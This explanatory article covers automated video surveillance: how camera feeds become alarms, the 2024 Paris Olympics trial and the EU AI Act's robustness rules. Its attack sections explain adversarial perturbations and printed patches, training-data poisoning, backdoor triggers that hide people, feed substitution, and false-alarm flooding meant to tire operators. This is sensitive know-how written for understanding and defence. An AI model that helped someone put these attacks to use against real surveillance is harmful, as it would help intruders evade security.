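# Automated video surveillance and attacks on its computer vision

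## How a camera feed becomes an alarm, and where it can be attacked

Automated video surveillance uses computer vision, software that extracts information from images, to turn camera footage into alarms, counts, tracks and searchable records. Shops, railways, factories, police forces and private households run such systems. Some owners want to send a guard to a break-in, while others want evidence afterwards or just a count of the people who use a corridor. In the surveillance pipeline, footage passes from the camera over a network to vision models, and a rule applied to their output raises an alarm or stores a record. An attacker can interfere with this pipeline at several points, from the clothes a person wears on camera to the data used to train the models.

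Surveillance cameras have long outnumbered the people who could watch them. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, put the number installed worldwide above one billion. *Human Factors of CCTV* (2012), a survey of research on control rooms, reports that most of the literature sets the limit for one operator at 16 live images, and that some studies found operators much less likely to detect an incident once each had more than 100 cameras. Operators can also miss incidents on the screens they are watching. In Donald's (2015) *Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, 73 working operators and novices detected half of the target behaviours and raised many false alarms. Novices and generalists became less vigilant over time, while specialists maintained their performance for the first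 hour and then improved.

Governments have turned to software for this reason. Korea's Smart City Solutions' *AI-based Selective Monitoring System* (2023) describes incidents that staff notice late because the monitors are showing other cameras, and proposes showing operators only the feeds that currently matter. Seoul planned to use such software on about 160,000 cameras by 2026. CNA's *Hong Kong rolls out AI facial recognition across CCTV network* (2026) reported that Hong Kong added facial recognition to its camera network in November 2026, along with functions to monitor crowds, read licence plates and track suspects.

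### One frame, from lens to database

Suppose a person crosses a fenced yard after closing time. A camera on the wall films at 1280 × 720 pixels and 30 frames a second. *From Lab to Field* (Yao, Rahimi Ardabili and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 cameras with this format connected to a vision system at a community college. Each frame has 921,600 pixels with three colour values each, so the raw stream would be about 83 million bytes a second. The camera therefore compresses the video before sending it. *The Security of IP-based Video Surveillance Systems* (Kalbo, Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the common arrangement, in which video is compressed with the H.264 standard, which saves space by encoding the motion between frames, and then sent in packets under a protocol for live media. The receiver gets an approximation of what the sensor recorded. Because busy scenes take more data than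 still ones, an eavesdropper can infer activity from the bandwidth of a stream even when it is encrypted.

The packets travel over one of three kinds of network. Some cameras have public Internet addresses, which anyone can contact. Others are on a network with no Internet connection, or on private networks that an encrypted tunnel connects across the Internet. The packets go to a network video recorder, which *Leveraging Operational Technology and the Internet of Things to Attack Smart Buildings* (2019) defines as the software or dedicated device that records and stores digital video from such cameras. The vision models may run on the camera, the recorder or a separate server. Yao and colleagues ran theirs on a server with four graphics processors on the college's local network.

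An object detector is usually the first model to process the decoded frame. It outputs bounding boxes, each a rectangle with a class and a confidence score. For the walker, it might output "person, 0.91" and a box 24 pixels wide and 60 pixels high, with its left edge at column 610 and its top edge at row 300. That box covers 1,440 pixels, many of which show gravel rather than the walker.

A segmentation model takes the same frame and produces a segmentation mask, which labels every pixel as person, road, background or another class. Inside the walker's box, perhaps 800 pixels are labeled "person" and the other 640 "background", so the mask shows the outline of legs and shoulders, which the box does not. The mask also labels the rest of the yard, for which the detector has no output. Many pipelines do without this stage. Yao and colleagues raised alarms from boxes and body poses, and used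 masks to protect people's privacy in the displayed video.

A tracker links the boxes in successive frames into tracks, each a sequence of boxes under one identity number. Boxes and masks describe single frames, so only the track records that the person now at the door came in by the gate ten seconds ago. Trackers often match boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. If the walker's box moves two pixels to the right between frames, the old and new boxes share 22 × 60 = 1,320 pixels and together cover 1,560. Their IoU is 85%, and the tracker treats them as the same person.

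To link tracks from different cameras, the college system uses another model to reduce each person's appearance to a list of numbers, and the server compares the lists. A person numbered 15 on camera 1 and 21 on camera 2 then receives one shared number, 1001. The database row for each sighting holds the time, camera, class, box, appearance features, both identity numbers and an anomaly score, but no picture. Such a database contains only what the models wrote into it, so a person the detector missed will be absent from later searches as well as from the alarms.

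The anomaly score comes from two more models. A pose estimator uses the pixels of each tracked person to locate their joints. An anomaly detector then takes sequences of these poses and scores how far the movement departs from the normal movement in its training data. Someone who strolls across the yard may well score low, so installers also write simpler rules, such as "no person inside this outline between eight in the evening and six in the morning". Korea's Smart City Solutions combines the two approaches in its list of events, which includes fence or window breaches, loitering, fights and sudden collapse.

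### From a detection to an alarm

Rules differ in how much evidence they require. In the college system, a prohibited object triggers an alert as soon as the detector's confidence reaches a threshold. Unusual behaviour triggers one only when the anomaly score stays at or above its threshold for three consecutive batches of 30 frames, about three seconds of footage. The message then passes through the server and a cloud service to a phone. The alert came an average of 26.76 seconds after the system detected an anomaly, long enough for the person in the yard to walk more than 35 metres.

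Systems wait for several frames before raising an alarm because single frames are noisy. A fire detector, for instance, also responds to clouds, steam and grey surfaces. Dumitru and Spînu tested the effect of waiting on 49 video clips, 24 with fire or smoke and 25 without. When any single-frame detection counted as an alarm, 13 of the 25 harmless clips set one off. When a detection had to persist over several frames, with IoU used to match the boxes, only one did, but the system missed one of the 24 clips with fire or smoke. A sample of 49 clips is too small to establish a false-alarm rate for a city, but the drop is too large to put down to chance. Their system also has a cooldown after each alarm, which suppresses repeats with the same camera, event type and subject, while two different unknown people still produce two alarms.

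Under such rules, an attacker who wants to fake an event must sustain a false detection across many frames. Hiding a real event may be easier, because a rule that counts consecutive detections restarts its count after each gap. Tracking makes hiding harder. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, point out that suppressing a detector in one frame may have little practical effect if the system recovers the person's identity afterwards.

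The last stage is human review. Zhao (2026) reported in *Hong Kong’s AI-powered surveillance camera network also safeguards national security* that the city's police force said officers would still review whatever its network flags. Research prototypes divide the work in the same way. *VESSI* (2026), for example, uses a model that answers written questions about images, and leaves the operator to interpret flagged frames. Such review can weed out false alarms, but it misses any event that never produced an alarm, unless someone happens to be watching that camera.

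### What sets surveillance apart

A surveillance camera films the same scene for months, so its software can use background subtraction to detect changes. It stores a model of the empty scene and marks pixels that differ from it as foreground. Moving leaves, shadows and headlights change pixels too, which made early motion alarms nearly useless outdoors. The fixed view also helps an attacker, who can take their time studying the scene.

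People in the picture are often tiny. The walker's box, for example, fills 0.16% of the frame. The fire detector of Dumitru and Spînu discards any candidate smaller than 0.3% of the frame as implausible, so it would reject a flame of the walker's size. When a person covers so few pixels and some of them change, a model has little other evidence to rely on.

At night, many sites switch to thermal cameras, which register heat, or use them alongside ordinary cameras. Dela Cruz and colleagues warn that an experiment on colour images may reveal little about such a site. A pattern in coloured ink may not show up in a thermal image, and an attacker facing both kinds of camera has to deceive both at once.

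Real intrusions are rare, so even a low error rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Sixteen cameras that each deliver one batch of frames a second produce about 1.4 million batches a day. If the software wrongly flags one batch in ten thousand, operators receive roughly 138 false alarms a day, and quite possibly no real ones. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the software more likely to miss a real intruder.

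Finally, some of the people on camera want the system to fail. Kalbo and colleagues list thieves, blackmailers and state agents among the likely attackers, and a thief would benefit from stopping the video from an area before a burglary. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023) describe how people designed masks, make-up and light-emitting glasses by hand to defeat recognition, before optimisation algorithms took over the design. They explain that such attacks are hard because a moving person appears at changing distances and angles, in changing light, and often on several cameras with different settings. How much the extra cameras help the defender depends on whether the system compares what they detect. *City Sentinel* (2026) describes most working installations as scattered single-purpose detectors on individual cameras, with no correlation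 of events between them.

### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to pixel values, computed to make a model give a wrong output. Nguyen and colleagues credit the discovery to a 2014 paper by Christian Szegedy and others, who found that changes too faint for people to notice could make a trained network misclassify an image. Write *f* for the model, *x* for the image and *y* for the correct output. The attacker looks for a perturbation *δ* such that

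*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, while the size of *δ* stays below a limit *ε*.

Measures of that size include the number of altered pixels, the Euclidean distance between the two images, and the largest change to any single pixel. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong output, and untargeted if any wrong output is enough.

The simplest recipe borrows the mathematics of training. During training, a computer calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters *θ* would alter the loss *L*, a number that measures how wrong the output is, and then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. An attacker holds the parameters fixed, calculates how a small change in each *pixel* would alter the loss, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step:

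*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ *L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*))

The gradient ∇ₓ *L* contains one number per pixel value. The sign function keeps only the sign of each number, +1 or −1, so almost every pixel value moves by exactly *ε* in the direction that increases the model's error.

A seven-pixel toy classifier is enough to show the effect. It multiplies the pixel values by the weights (1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1), adds the products to get a score *s*, and computes the probability that the yard is empty as 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). For the pixel values (1, 3, 2, 0, 2, 1, 1), the score is −2, so the classifier correctly gives "person" a probability of 88% and "empty" 12%. The attacker now adds 0.5 to each pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.5 from each pixel with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by 0.5, so the score rises by 3.5 to 1.5, and the probability of "empty" rises to 82%.

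*Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) uses the same jump from 12% to 82% to illustrate an explanation by Ian Goodfellow and others that many tiny changes, all in the harmful direction, add up. The toy example's step of 0.5 is large relative to pixel values between 0 and 3. But a 720p frame has nearly 2.8 million values instead of seven, and with that many terms, a far smaller step can shift the score as much. Real networks are not linear, however, and researchers have not agreed on why perturbations work. Another proposed explanation is insufficient training data. Stronger attacks repeat the small step many times and recalculate the gradient after each one.

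To calculate that gradient, the attacker needs the model's internal parameters. An attack that uses them is called white-box. In a black-box attack, the attacker works without the parameters, either by sending images to the model and observing its outputs or by building a substitute model and attacking that. The second method depends on transfer, which means that an attack computed on one model also succeeds against another. Guesmi and colleagues put transfer attacks in a separate "grey-box" category, although these attacks do not require knowledge of the victim's parameters either.

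An attacker can realistically obtain white-box knowledge of some systems. Yao and colleagues ran their detector, tracker and pose estimator with the weights that the models' developers had published, and did no further training. Anyone who learned which models the college used could download identical copies. Attackers can't do this with closed commercial products, but the products' owners can't inspect the models either. The secrecy also provides limited protection, because attacks developed on one model can also work on another.

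In live video at 30 frames a second, an attacker who computes a new perturbation for each frame has 33 milliseconds to do it. The attacker can instead compute a universal perturbation in advance and add it to every frame. A universal perturbation is a single fixed perturbation that works on many images, including images not used to compute it.

All of this assumes that the attacker controls the digital image. Printing and filming destroy faint pixel changes, so attacks in the physical world rely on visible patterns. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern confined to one area of the image, which someone can in principle print and place in the scene. In the usual method, as Nguyen and colleagues describe it, a computer pastes a draft pattern into many training images and varies the brightness, blur, size and angle to imitate real filming. It then measures how well the model still performs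 and adjusts the pattern to make the model perform worse. The calculation also penalises patterns that a printer could not reproduce or that look unnatural.

Researchers also use IoU to measure attacks on masks, comparing the mask the model produces with a reference mask. A score of 100% is a perfect match. When people are small in the image, the choice of class matters greatly. If the model labels all 800 of the walker's pixels as background, the IoU for "person" falls to zero, while the IoU for "background" remains at 99.9%. A score dominated by the background would hide the model's failure to detect the walker.

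### Where an attacker can act, and to what end

Anyone who can walk into the camera's view can attack through the scene itself. The attacker needs no password, but has to cope with distance, weather and the camera's angle.

To attack through the camera or the network, an attacker needs stream access, which is the ability to alter or replace the digital video between the camera and the model. An outsider might gain this access through a poorly protected device, and an insider may already have it. The attacker can then freeze the picture or substitute another without using machine learning. Cutting the cable is simpler, but operators may notice the blank screen.

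An attacker can compromise a surveillance system during training, long before it is installed. In a poisoning attack, someone plants misleading examples in the training data. A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a model during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is in view, so the model passes ordinary tests. Builders of surveillance systems rely heavily on training material from strangers. Dumitru and Spînu trained their weapon detector on two public image collections and gathered their vandalism footage from YouTube, checking by hand the clips they kept.

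An attack on the model's input adds a perturbation to otherwise genuine frames. An attacker can do this, for example, by gaining access to the stream or running malicious software on the server. Where the frames are changed affects what the operator sees. In Dumitru and Spînu's system, each detector works on its own copy of the frame, so a change to one copy would not affect the picture on the monitor.

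At each of these places an attacker may want to hide an event, invent one, or overload the system or its operators.

| Place | Hide an event | Invent an event | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene | An intruder wears a printed pattern computed to defeat a person detector | A poster makes the detector report a person who is not there | Many such posters flood the operators with ghost detections |
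| The camera and network | A looped clip of the empty yard replaces the live feed | An old recording of a break-in replaces the live feed | Junk traffic exhausts the recorder |
| The model's training | A backdoor makes the model label anyone with a certain badge as background | A backdoor makes the model report a weapon whenever the badge is in view | Mislabelled training images raise the rate of false alarms |
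| The model's input | A perturbation removes the intruder from the mask | A perturbation adds a person to the mask of an empty yard | A perturbation creates so many false boxes that later stages fall behind |

Some attacks fit more than one column. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe identity switches, in which a tracker attaches one person's number to somebody else. The system still reports that a person crossed the yard, but it records the wrong person, which hides the one who crossed and implicates another. An attack with one aim can also support an attack with another. For example, a burst of false alarms at the front gate may keep the operators busy while someone climbs the back fence.

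## The 2024 Paris Olympics trial of automated video analysis

In 2024, French police, two transport operators and one city ran automated video analysis on about 800 surveillance cameras at some thirty events, including the Paris Olympics. There are no known attacks on the software, so the results show how a deployed system performs when no one is trying to fool it.

Article 10 of *Loi no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023), the law that prepared France for the Games, authorised the trial and required an evaluation. A committee of parliamentarians, outside experts and the operators delivered the evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), in January 2025. The law committee of the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, then questioned the operators, obtained further data from them and published its own assessment the same year.

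### Eight events and no faces

An August 2023 decree allowed the software to detect only eight things: an abandoned object, a weapon, a person or vehicle moving against the normal direction, a person or vehicle in a forbidden or sensitive zone, a person on the ground after a fall, a crowd movement, an overly dense crowd, and the start of a fire.

The law banned face recognition and any other processing of biometric data, such as measurements of the face or body that can identify a person. It also barred operators from linking the software automatically to other files of personal data. The software worked only in real time, and its sole output was an alert naming the event it had detected. An operator then assessed the scene and decided whether to send anyone. No alert could by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about a person. Prefects, who represent the state locally, authorised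 each deployment for up to a month at a time.

The Paris police used up to about 190 cameras in a single deployment. The national railway, SNCF, and the Paris transport operator, RATP, used up to 300 each, all in the Paris region. Cannes ran the software at its film festival and Christmas market, among other events. Counts of separate deployments range from 33 to 47, even within the Sénat's report. The total cost was about €0.9 million.

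The interior ministry bought finished software for all of these organisations, so none of them chose its own. The police, SNCF and RATP used Cityvision, made by the French company Wintics, and Cannes used a product from Videtics. A third supplier, ChapsVision, won a contract, but nobody put its product into operation. The findings are therefore mostly about Cityvision, and SNCF regretted that it could not test several products side by side.

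The ministry also excluded software that keeps learning from footage after installation. An attacker therefore could not retrain the Paris models by acting in front of a camera, as might be possible with a system that learns on site. But any weakness in the models would remain until the supplier replaced them.

To set up each camera, operators first chose which of the eight events made sense for its view, drew polygons on the picture to mark the zones to watch, and set thresholds, such as a number of people per square metre. They then ran the software live without sending alerts to the control room, and adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms. SNCF wanted days or weeks for this calibration, to cover different crowds, light, weather, animals, objects and maintenance staff. But the rules required an official from the interior ministry to be present throughout, which cut the time short.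 Cannes complained that a marathon, for example, was over before anyone could correct the settings.

### How often the alerts were right

The evaluation committee sorted the eight events into four groups by how well the software detected them.

| Verdict | Events | What the operators recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly satisfactory | Entry into a forbidden zone, wrong direction, excessive crowd density | Intrusion alerts: 21% false at RATP, 26% at SNCF. Density alerts: 12% false at RATP, none of 28 at SNCF |
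| Uncertain | Crowd movement | Very few alerts |
| Uneven | Abandoned objects, weapons | Only Cannes tried to detect weapons |
| Very unsatisfactory | Fires, people on the ground | SNCF and RATP tried neither |

RATP handled 2,083 alerts during the Olympics. Intrusions made up 80% of them and density 15%, although the Sénat also gives their combined share as 91% rather than 95%. Based on the separate percentages, about 350 of roughly 1,670 intrusion alerts were false. At SNCF, intrusions made up 57% of alerts over the whole trial. The senators give a count of 1,552 with that percentage, but it is unclear whether they mean intrusion alerts or all alerts.

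The senators call the share of alerts that are correct a rate of "true positives". Statisticians usually call this share precision. It differs from recall, which is the share of real events that the software detects. A system that raised only one alert, which was correct, and missed a hundred other intrusions would have a precision of 100% and a recall of about 1%.

The evaluation committee separated technical false positives, in which the software made a mistake, from operational ones, in which it worked properly but nobody needed the alert. For example, a worker with permission to be in a closed area would set off a correct intrusion alert, and a forgotten cleaning bucket would set off a correct abandoned-object alert. SNCF separately measured how many of the alerts its operators handled were of practical interest.

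Few alerts led anyone to intervene on the ground. The Paris police recorded one intervention and SNCF seven, mostly for intrusions, against more than 1,500 alerts on its network. The senators warn against judging the software by this number alone, since an operator can often deal with an alert by looking at the screen. The Games were also an unusual time to measure the software's usefulness, because the security forces had an average of 30,000 officers a day in the Paris region, who noticed most incidents themselves. SNCF left out the two stations serving the Stade de France because so many officers were already there. The police found the software more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it covered a large uninhabited island without permanent patrols.

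### Why some events are harder

Intrusion is the simplest of these events for software to recognise. The detector only has to find a person or vehicle inside a marked zone, and people and vehicles are among the most common objects in training data. The software cannot determine from the picture whether the person has permission to be there.

Measuring crowd density requires counting people, but the count doesn't have to be exact. If the threshold is 200 people in a zone and 260 are present, a detector can miss 50 of them and still correctly raise an alarm. Errors matter mainly when the crowd is close to the threshold. A crowd also lasts for minutes, so the software has many chances to count it correctly.

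Abandoned objects, such as suitcases, paper bags and boxes, have no typical appearance, and the software has to distinguish them from the bins and equipment that belong in the station. It also has to establish that the object has stayed put and that its owner has left, while passengers keep walking in front of it. Waiting longer gives better evidence of abandonment, but systems that use background subtraction gradually absorb a motionless object into their model of the empty scene. Before the trial, SNCF and RATP had joined a European research programme, PREVENT PCP, which tried to detect luggage and also to identify and follow its owners, but the Paris software could not use biometric identification.

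### Rare events and mostly false alarms

A precision of 74% or 79% says as much about the site as about the software, because it depends on how often the event really happens. An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose software watches 300 cameras around the clock and classifies every minute of footage as normal or as an intrusion, which makes 432,000 decisions a day. Ten of those minutes contain a real intrusion. The software detects 90% of intrusions and wrongly flags one normal minute in a thousand. It will raise 9 correct alarms and about 432 false ones:

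share of alarms that are real = 9 / (9 + 432) ≈ 2%

The 0.1% error rate applies to nearly 432,000 normal minutes, while the 90% detection rate applies to only ten intrusions. To reach SNCF's 74% with the same ten intrusions, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one normal minute in 137,000.

If passengers at another site kept taking a short cut through a closed corridor, so that 1,000 minutes a day contained an intrusion, the same software would raise 900 correct alarms and 431 false ones, and 68% of its alarms would be real. The results from crowded Olympic stations may therefore overstate how well the software would work in a quiet building where almost nobody trespasses. The rarity of fires may also have contributed to the poor results for detecting them, though the published assessment doesn't separate that effect from weaknesses in the detector.

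An attacker can use false alarms to get a real one ignored. In the first example, an operator dismisses 48 alarms for each one that matters. If someone repeatedly triggers harmless alarms on one camera, night after night, the operator has good reason to expect the next to be false too, and may answer more slowly or stop watching that camera's alerts. The site's owner may also raise the detection threshold, which makes the system more likely to miss a later intruder. The attacker needs no access to the network and no knowledge of the model. The French safeguard of sending every alert to a person offers little protection, because the attack exploits that person's limited attention.

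### The events nobody counted

Recall is harder to measure than precision, because someone has to search hours of footage for events that should have set off an alert, or stage such events and see whether the software responds. SNCF had planned to measure recall, but told the Sénat that the conditions and deadlines of the trial had not allowed it. The other operators ran no staged tests either. The evaluation committee regretted that staff had not tested the software by leaving objects behind, simulating fires and walking into closed areas.

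The evaluation also did not test deliberate deception. The operators did not establish how often the software noticed an ordinary intruder, let alone one who wore an adversarial patch or had altered the video stream. Their alert logs omit anyone the software missed, so somebody could have fooled it in 2024 without appearing in them.

During SNCF's calibration in April 2024, a vandalised camera malfunctioned and distorted the number of alerts so much that the railway had to correct for it before making comparisons. This crude physical damage was easy to notice because it produced extra alerts.

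The law included some protection against tampering. Suppliers had to secure their training data and test the software in conditions similar to real use. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, carried out nine inspections, which covered the security of the collected data among other things. These measures make it harder to poison the training data or steal footage. But the technical requirements in Article 10 do not mention images designed to mislead the model, so a supplier could meet them without testing the software on such images.

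### From a trial for the Games to one until 2030

The trial was due to end on 31 March 2025. The evaluation committee had called the technology's operational value "limited but real", and the senators thought the results too weak to justify either making it permanent or abandoning it. They recommended a longer trial that would not depend on big events. Parliament first tried to extend the trial through a bill on transport security. In April 2025 the Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French laws, held that the extension was unrelated to that bill, as the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounted in a submission to the court.

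The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics revived the trial until 31 December 2027. *Amendement N° CL45* (Guitton, Bordes and colleagues, 2025) would have ended it a year earlier, but it failed. Before the 2027 end date, a security law known as RIPOST extended the trial again, to the end of 2030. The Conseil constitutionnel upheld most of that law on 14 August 2026 (RTL, *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"*, 2026).

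The new rules also let operators use the software at political events such as international summits, and in or around buildings and public places at particular risk of terrorism or serious violence. In the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 907* (2026), the government gave a tourist site as an example and argued that more varied and frequent use would provide more to learn from. The interior minister decides which places qualify. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), the list of places and the suppliers were still unknown in September 2026.

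According to La Quadrature du Net, each authorisation lasts up to three months and can be renewed for as long as the threat lasts. It expects near-permanent surveillance in practice. Under the text that the Sénat adopted in July, the three-month limit applied only in exceptional circumstances, and sites at permanent risk could use the software for as long as they had permission for their cameras. Under either version, operators would have far more time for calibration and staged tests than they had in 2024.

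### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with deliberate deception more directly. Article 15 requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design them for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance.

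The article then requires providers to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks specific to AI. These include data poisoning, model poisoning (manipulating ready-made components that a developer builds into a system) and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err). A printed patch and an invisible perturbation would both count as adversarial examples. The general duty to resist tampering could still cover a looped recording, which is not an adversarial example. Article 15 sets no maximum success rate for attacks, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves room for argument over how much testing is enough.

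Automated video surveillance is not high-risk as a whole. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that generally count, and they include:

- remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd;
- biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition;
- detecting, recognising or identifying people for border control;
- monitoring the behaviour of workers, or of students during tests;
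- safety components of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating or electricity supply.

A separate ban, with narrow exceptions, covers police use of real-time face recognition in public places. The high-risk list also includes some police tools for profiling people or assessing their risk of offending, and these might include software that scores individuals as suspicious. The list does not mention software that detects people in a closed railway corridor, measures crowd density or looks for abandoned bags. Article 15 could therefore apply to a border agency's person detector but not to a similar detector in a Paris station.

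The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as machinery. The National Law Review reported the postponement in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

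## What segmentation masks decide on a fixed camera

The operators in the French trial drew zones on the picture, and the software had to detect what entered them. On a fixed camera, the traditional way to do this is background subtraction, which compares each frame with a stored empty scene. This produces the simplest kind of segmentation mask, which labels each pixel as either foreground or background. Alarms, counts, tracks and the blurring of passers-by can all depend on this mask. It can fail even without an attacker, for instance when someone stands still for too long.

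### From a stored picture to a mask

*Background Subtraction in Real Applications* (Bouwmans and Garcia-Garcia, 2019) describes a method with one preparatory step and two steps that repeat for every frame. In the preparatory step, the software computes a background picture *B* from a series of training frames. It can, for example, take the median of each pixel's values, so that someone who crosses the view during a few of those frames does not appear in *B*.

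For each new frame *I*(t), the software then compares every pixel with the same pixel in the stored background. If the difference exceeds a threshold *T*, the pixel is foreground:

mask(t) = 1 if |*I*(t) − *B*(t−1)| > *T*, and 0 otherwise

Finally, it mixes a little of the new frame into the background:

*B*(t) = (1 − *a*) *B*(t−1) + *a* *I*(t)

The learning rate *a* is the weight of the newest frame. With *a* = 0.01, the new background is 99% old background and 1% newest frame. Without this update, the change in light from noon to evening would slowly turn the whole yard into foreground. *Adaptive background mixture models for real-time tracking* (Stauffer and Grimson, 1999) says that most researchers had already abandoned fixed backgrounds, because errors accumulate unless someone keeps resetting the background.

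### How a motionless object disappears

The same update erases things that stop moving. Suppose a pixel shows asphalt with a grey level of 90, on a scale from 0 to 255, and someone puts down a pale suitcase with a grey level of 190. The difference is 100, well above a threshold of 30, so the suitcase appears in the mask. But the update moves the stored value from 90 to 91, which reduces the difference to 99. After *n* frames the difference is

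100 × 0.99ⁿ

The suitcase's difference from the background model is 30.2 after 119 frames and 29.9 after 120, which is below the threshold. At 25 frames a second, the suitcase vanishes from the mask after 4.8 seconds, although it is still in full view. An object with half the contrast lasts 51 frames, or about two seconds.

Removing the suitcase at that moment causes a second error. The stored background has risen to 160, so the bare asphalt now differs from it by 70 and appears as foreground. This false object, known as a ghost, takes another 85 frames to fade.

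A lower learning rate delays the absorption. To keep the suitcase in the mask for a minute, *a* would have to be below about 0.0008. The background would then adapt just as slowly to other changes. If a lamp brightened the whole yard by 100 grey levels, the yard would stay in the mask for a minute.

Another remedy is to update only the pixels that the mask currently labels as background, so that the suitcase can't contaminate the stored picture. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025), a survey of object detection, describes a traffic-monitoring method from 1994 that used this selective updating. In *ViBe*, Barnich and Van Droogenbroeck call this a conservative policy and updating every pixel a blind one. They point out that the conservative policy can leave a ghost in place forever. If a car is parked in view when the system starts and later drives away, the uncovered ground doesn't match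 the stored car. The software labels the ground as foreground, so it never updates those pixels and the mismatch remains.

As a compromise, some systems count how long each pixel has been foreground and absorb it into the background once the count reaches a limit. This eventually clears ghosts, but it also absorbs a suitcase that stays long enough. Others keep both a short-term and a long-term background.

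ViBe stores 20 past values for each pixel and labels the pixel as background if at least two of them are close to its current value. A background pixel updates its store at random, about once in 16 frames, and when it does, it also passes its value to a randomly chosen neighbour. This makes ghosts fade quickly, because the uncovered ground usually resembles the ground around it. A suitcase on asphalt stays marked as foreground longer, because the values that spread in from its edges look like asphalt and don't match it. An object whose colour resembles its surroundings is absorbed into the background sooner.

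### Several backgrounds for one pixel

A single stored value can't describe a pixel that shows a leaf one moment and sky the next. Stauffer and Grimson therefore gave each pixel a mixture of three to five Gaussians, bell-shaped distributions that each describe one recurring colour. Each Gaussian has a mean, a variance and a weight, roughly the share of recent frames it accounts for. A new pixel value matches a Gaussian if it lies within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. If it matches none, the system replaces the least probable Gaussian with a new one centred on that value.

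To choose which Gaussians represent background, the system then ranks them by weight divided by standard deviation, which favours colours that are frequent and steady. It accepts them in order until their weights add up to more than a chosen share of the data. Leaf and sky can both qualify as background at the same pixel, so the mask no longer marks a swaying branch as foreground.

A stationary object can still become background, and the formula lets this happen quickly. Suppose one Gaussian accounts for a pixel's entire history when the suitcase covers it, the learning rate is 0.01 and the chosen share is 70%. The old Gaussian loses 1% of its weight with each frame and falls below 70% after 36 frames. The system then has to count the suitcase's Gaussian as background too, so the suitcase disappears from the mask after about 1.4 seconds, however strongly it contrasts with the ground. Cutting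 the learning rate to 0.001 extends this to 14 seconds. The asphalt's Gaussian survives, so removing the suitcase leaves little or no ghost, which is an advantage over the running average.

Stauffer and Grimson ran their system almost continuously for 16 months, through rain and snow, on a workstation that processed 11 to 13 small frames a second. Twenty years later, Bouwmans and Garcia-Garcia found that most real applications still relied on simple medians and filters or on older models such as Stauffer and Grimson's and ViBe. They blamed the memory and processing time that newer methods need, and also found that traffic engineers and animal researchers were often unaware that some recent methods are fast enough.

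### Networks that learn the foreground

Newer methods train a neural network to produce the mask from examples in which the foreground is already marked. *Learning Multi-scale Features for Foreground Segmentation* (Lim and Keles, 2018) used an encoder-decoder, which condenses the image into abstract features and then expands them into a label for every pixel. It needed only a few training examples, which suits a fixed camera because a few marked frames show most of what the background can look like.

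High scores for such networks can be misleading. *BSUV-Net* (2020) points out that FgSegNet, the forerunner of Lim and Keles's network, was trained on 200 frames of each test video and scored on the remaining frames. Its performance dropped significantly on videos it had not been trained on. A company that installs hundreds of cameras would have to label frames from each one or accept weaker results.

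Night footage and low frame rates, both common in surveillance, remain difficult even when a network has trained on the scene. *Thinking from Another Side of the Box* (2026) trained networks on slices through a stack of video frames, each following one line of the picture over time. It tested them on 53 videos from CDnet 2014, a standard collection for background subtraction, and measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect mask. The method scored 0.98 on simple scenes, but 0.88 at night and 0.84 on video with a low frame rate.

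Another approach combines background subtraction with semantic segmentation, which labels pixels by class. Background subtraction detects changes without identifying what changed. A semantic network can recognise a person but, on its own, has no record of the empty scene. An early combination by Marc Braham and others used the semantic labels to correct the finished mask. Its semantic network processed fewer than seven frames a second, even with small images and a powerful graphics card.

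*Background Subtraction with Real-time Semantic Segmentation* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) made the idea fast enough for live video by using a faster network and, if necessary, running it only once every few frames. It also fed the corrected mask back to the background model. If the semantic network recognises a moving shadow as road, for example, the system can remove the shadow from the mask and update the background correctly. The feedback can also spread mistakes. If the network labels a motionless person as road, the system may start to store that person as background, and the network and the background model then make the same error.

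### Camouflage and changes of light

A person can escape a threshold test just by resembling the background. With a threshold of 30, a coat with a grey level of 60 in front of asphalt at 45 produces no foreground. A dark coat can also vanish while the face and hands remain, and a later filter then discards these fragments as too small to be a person. Cameras that compare colours have more information to use, but many of them produce a nearly colourless picture at night.

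Changes of light have the opposite effect, turning unchanged surfaces into false foreground. When a cloud clears or someone switches on the lamps, thousands of these surfaces exceed the threshold at once, and a real intruder is hard to separate from them. Stauffer and Grimson's system needed 10 to 20 seconds to settle after a quick change in cloud cover. *Wallflower*, by Toyama, Krumm and colleagues, handles such changes with a separate component that monitors the whole frame and switches to a more suitable background when most of the frame changes suddenly. Another component fills holes inside objects, which appear because the middle of a large, evenly coloured object can look the same from one frame to the next even while the object moves.

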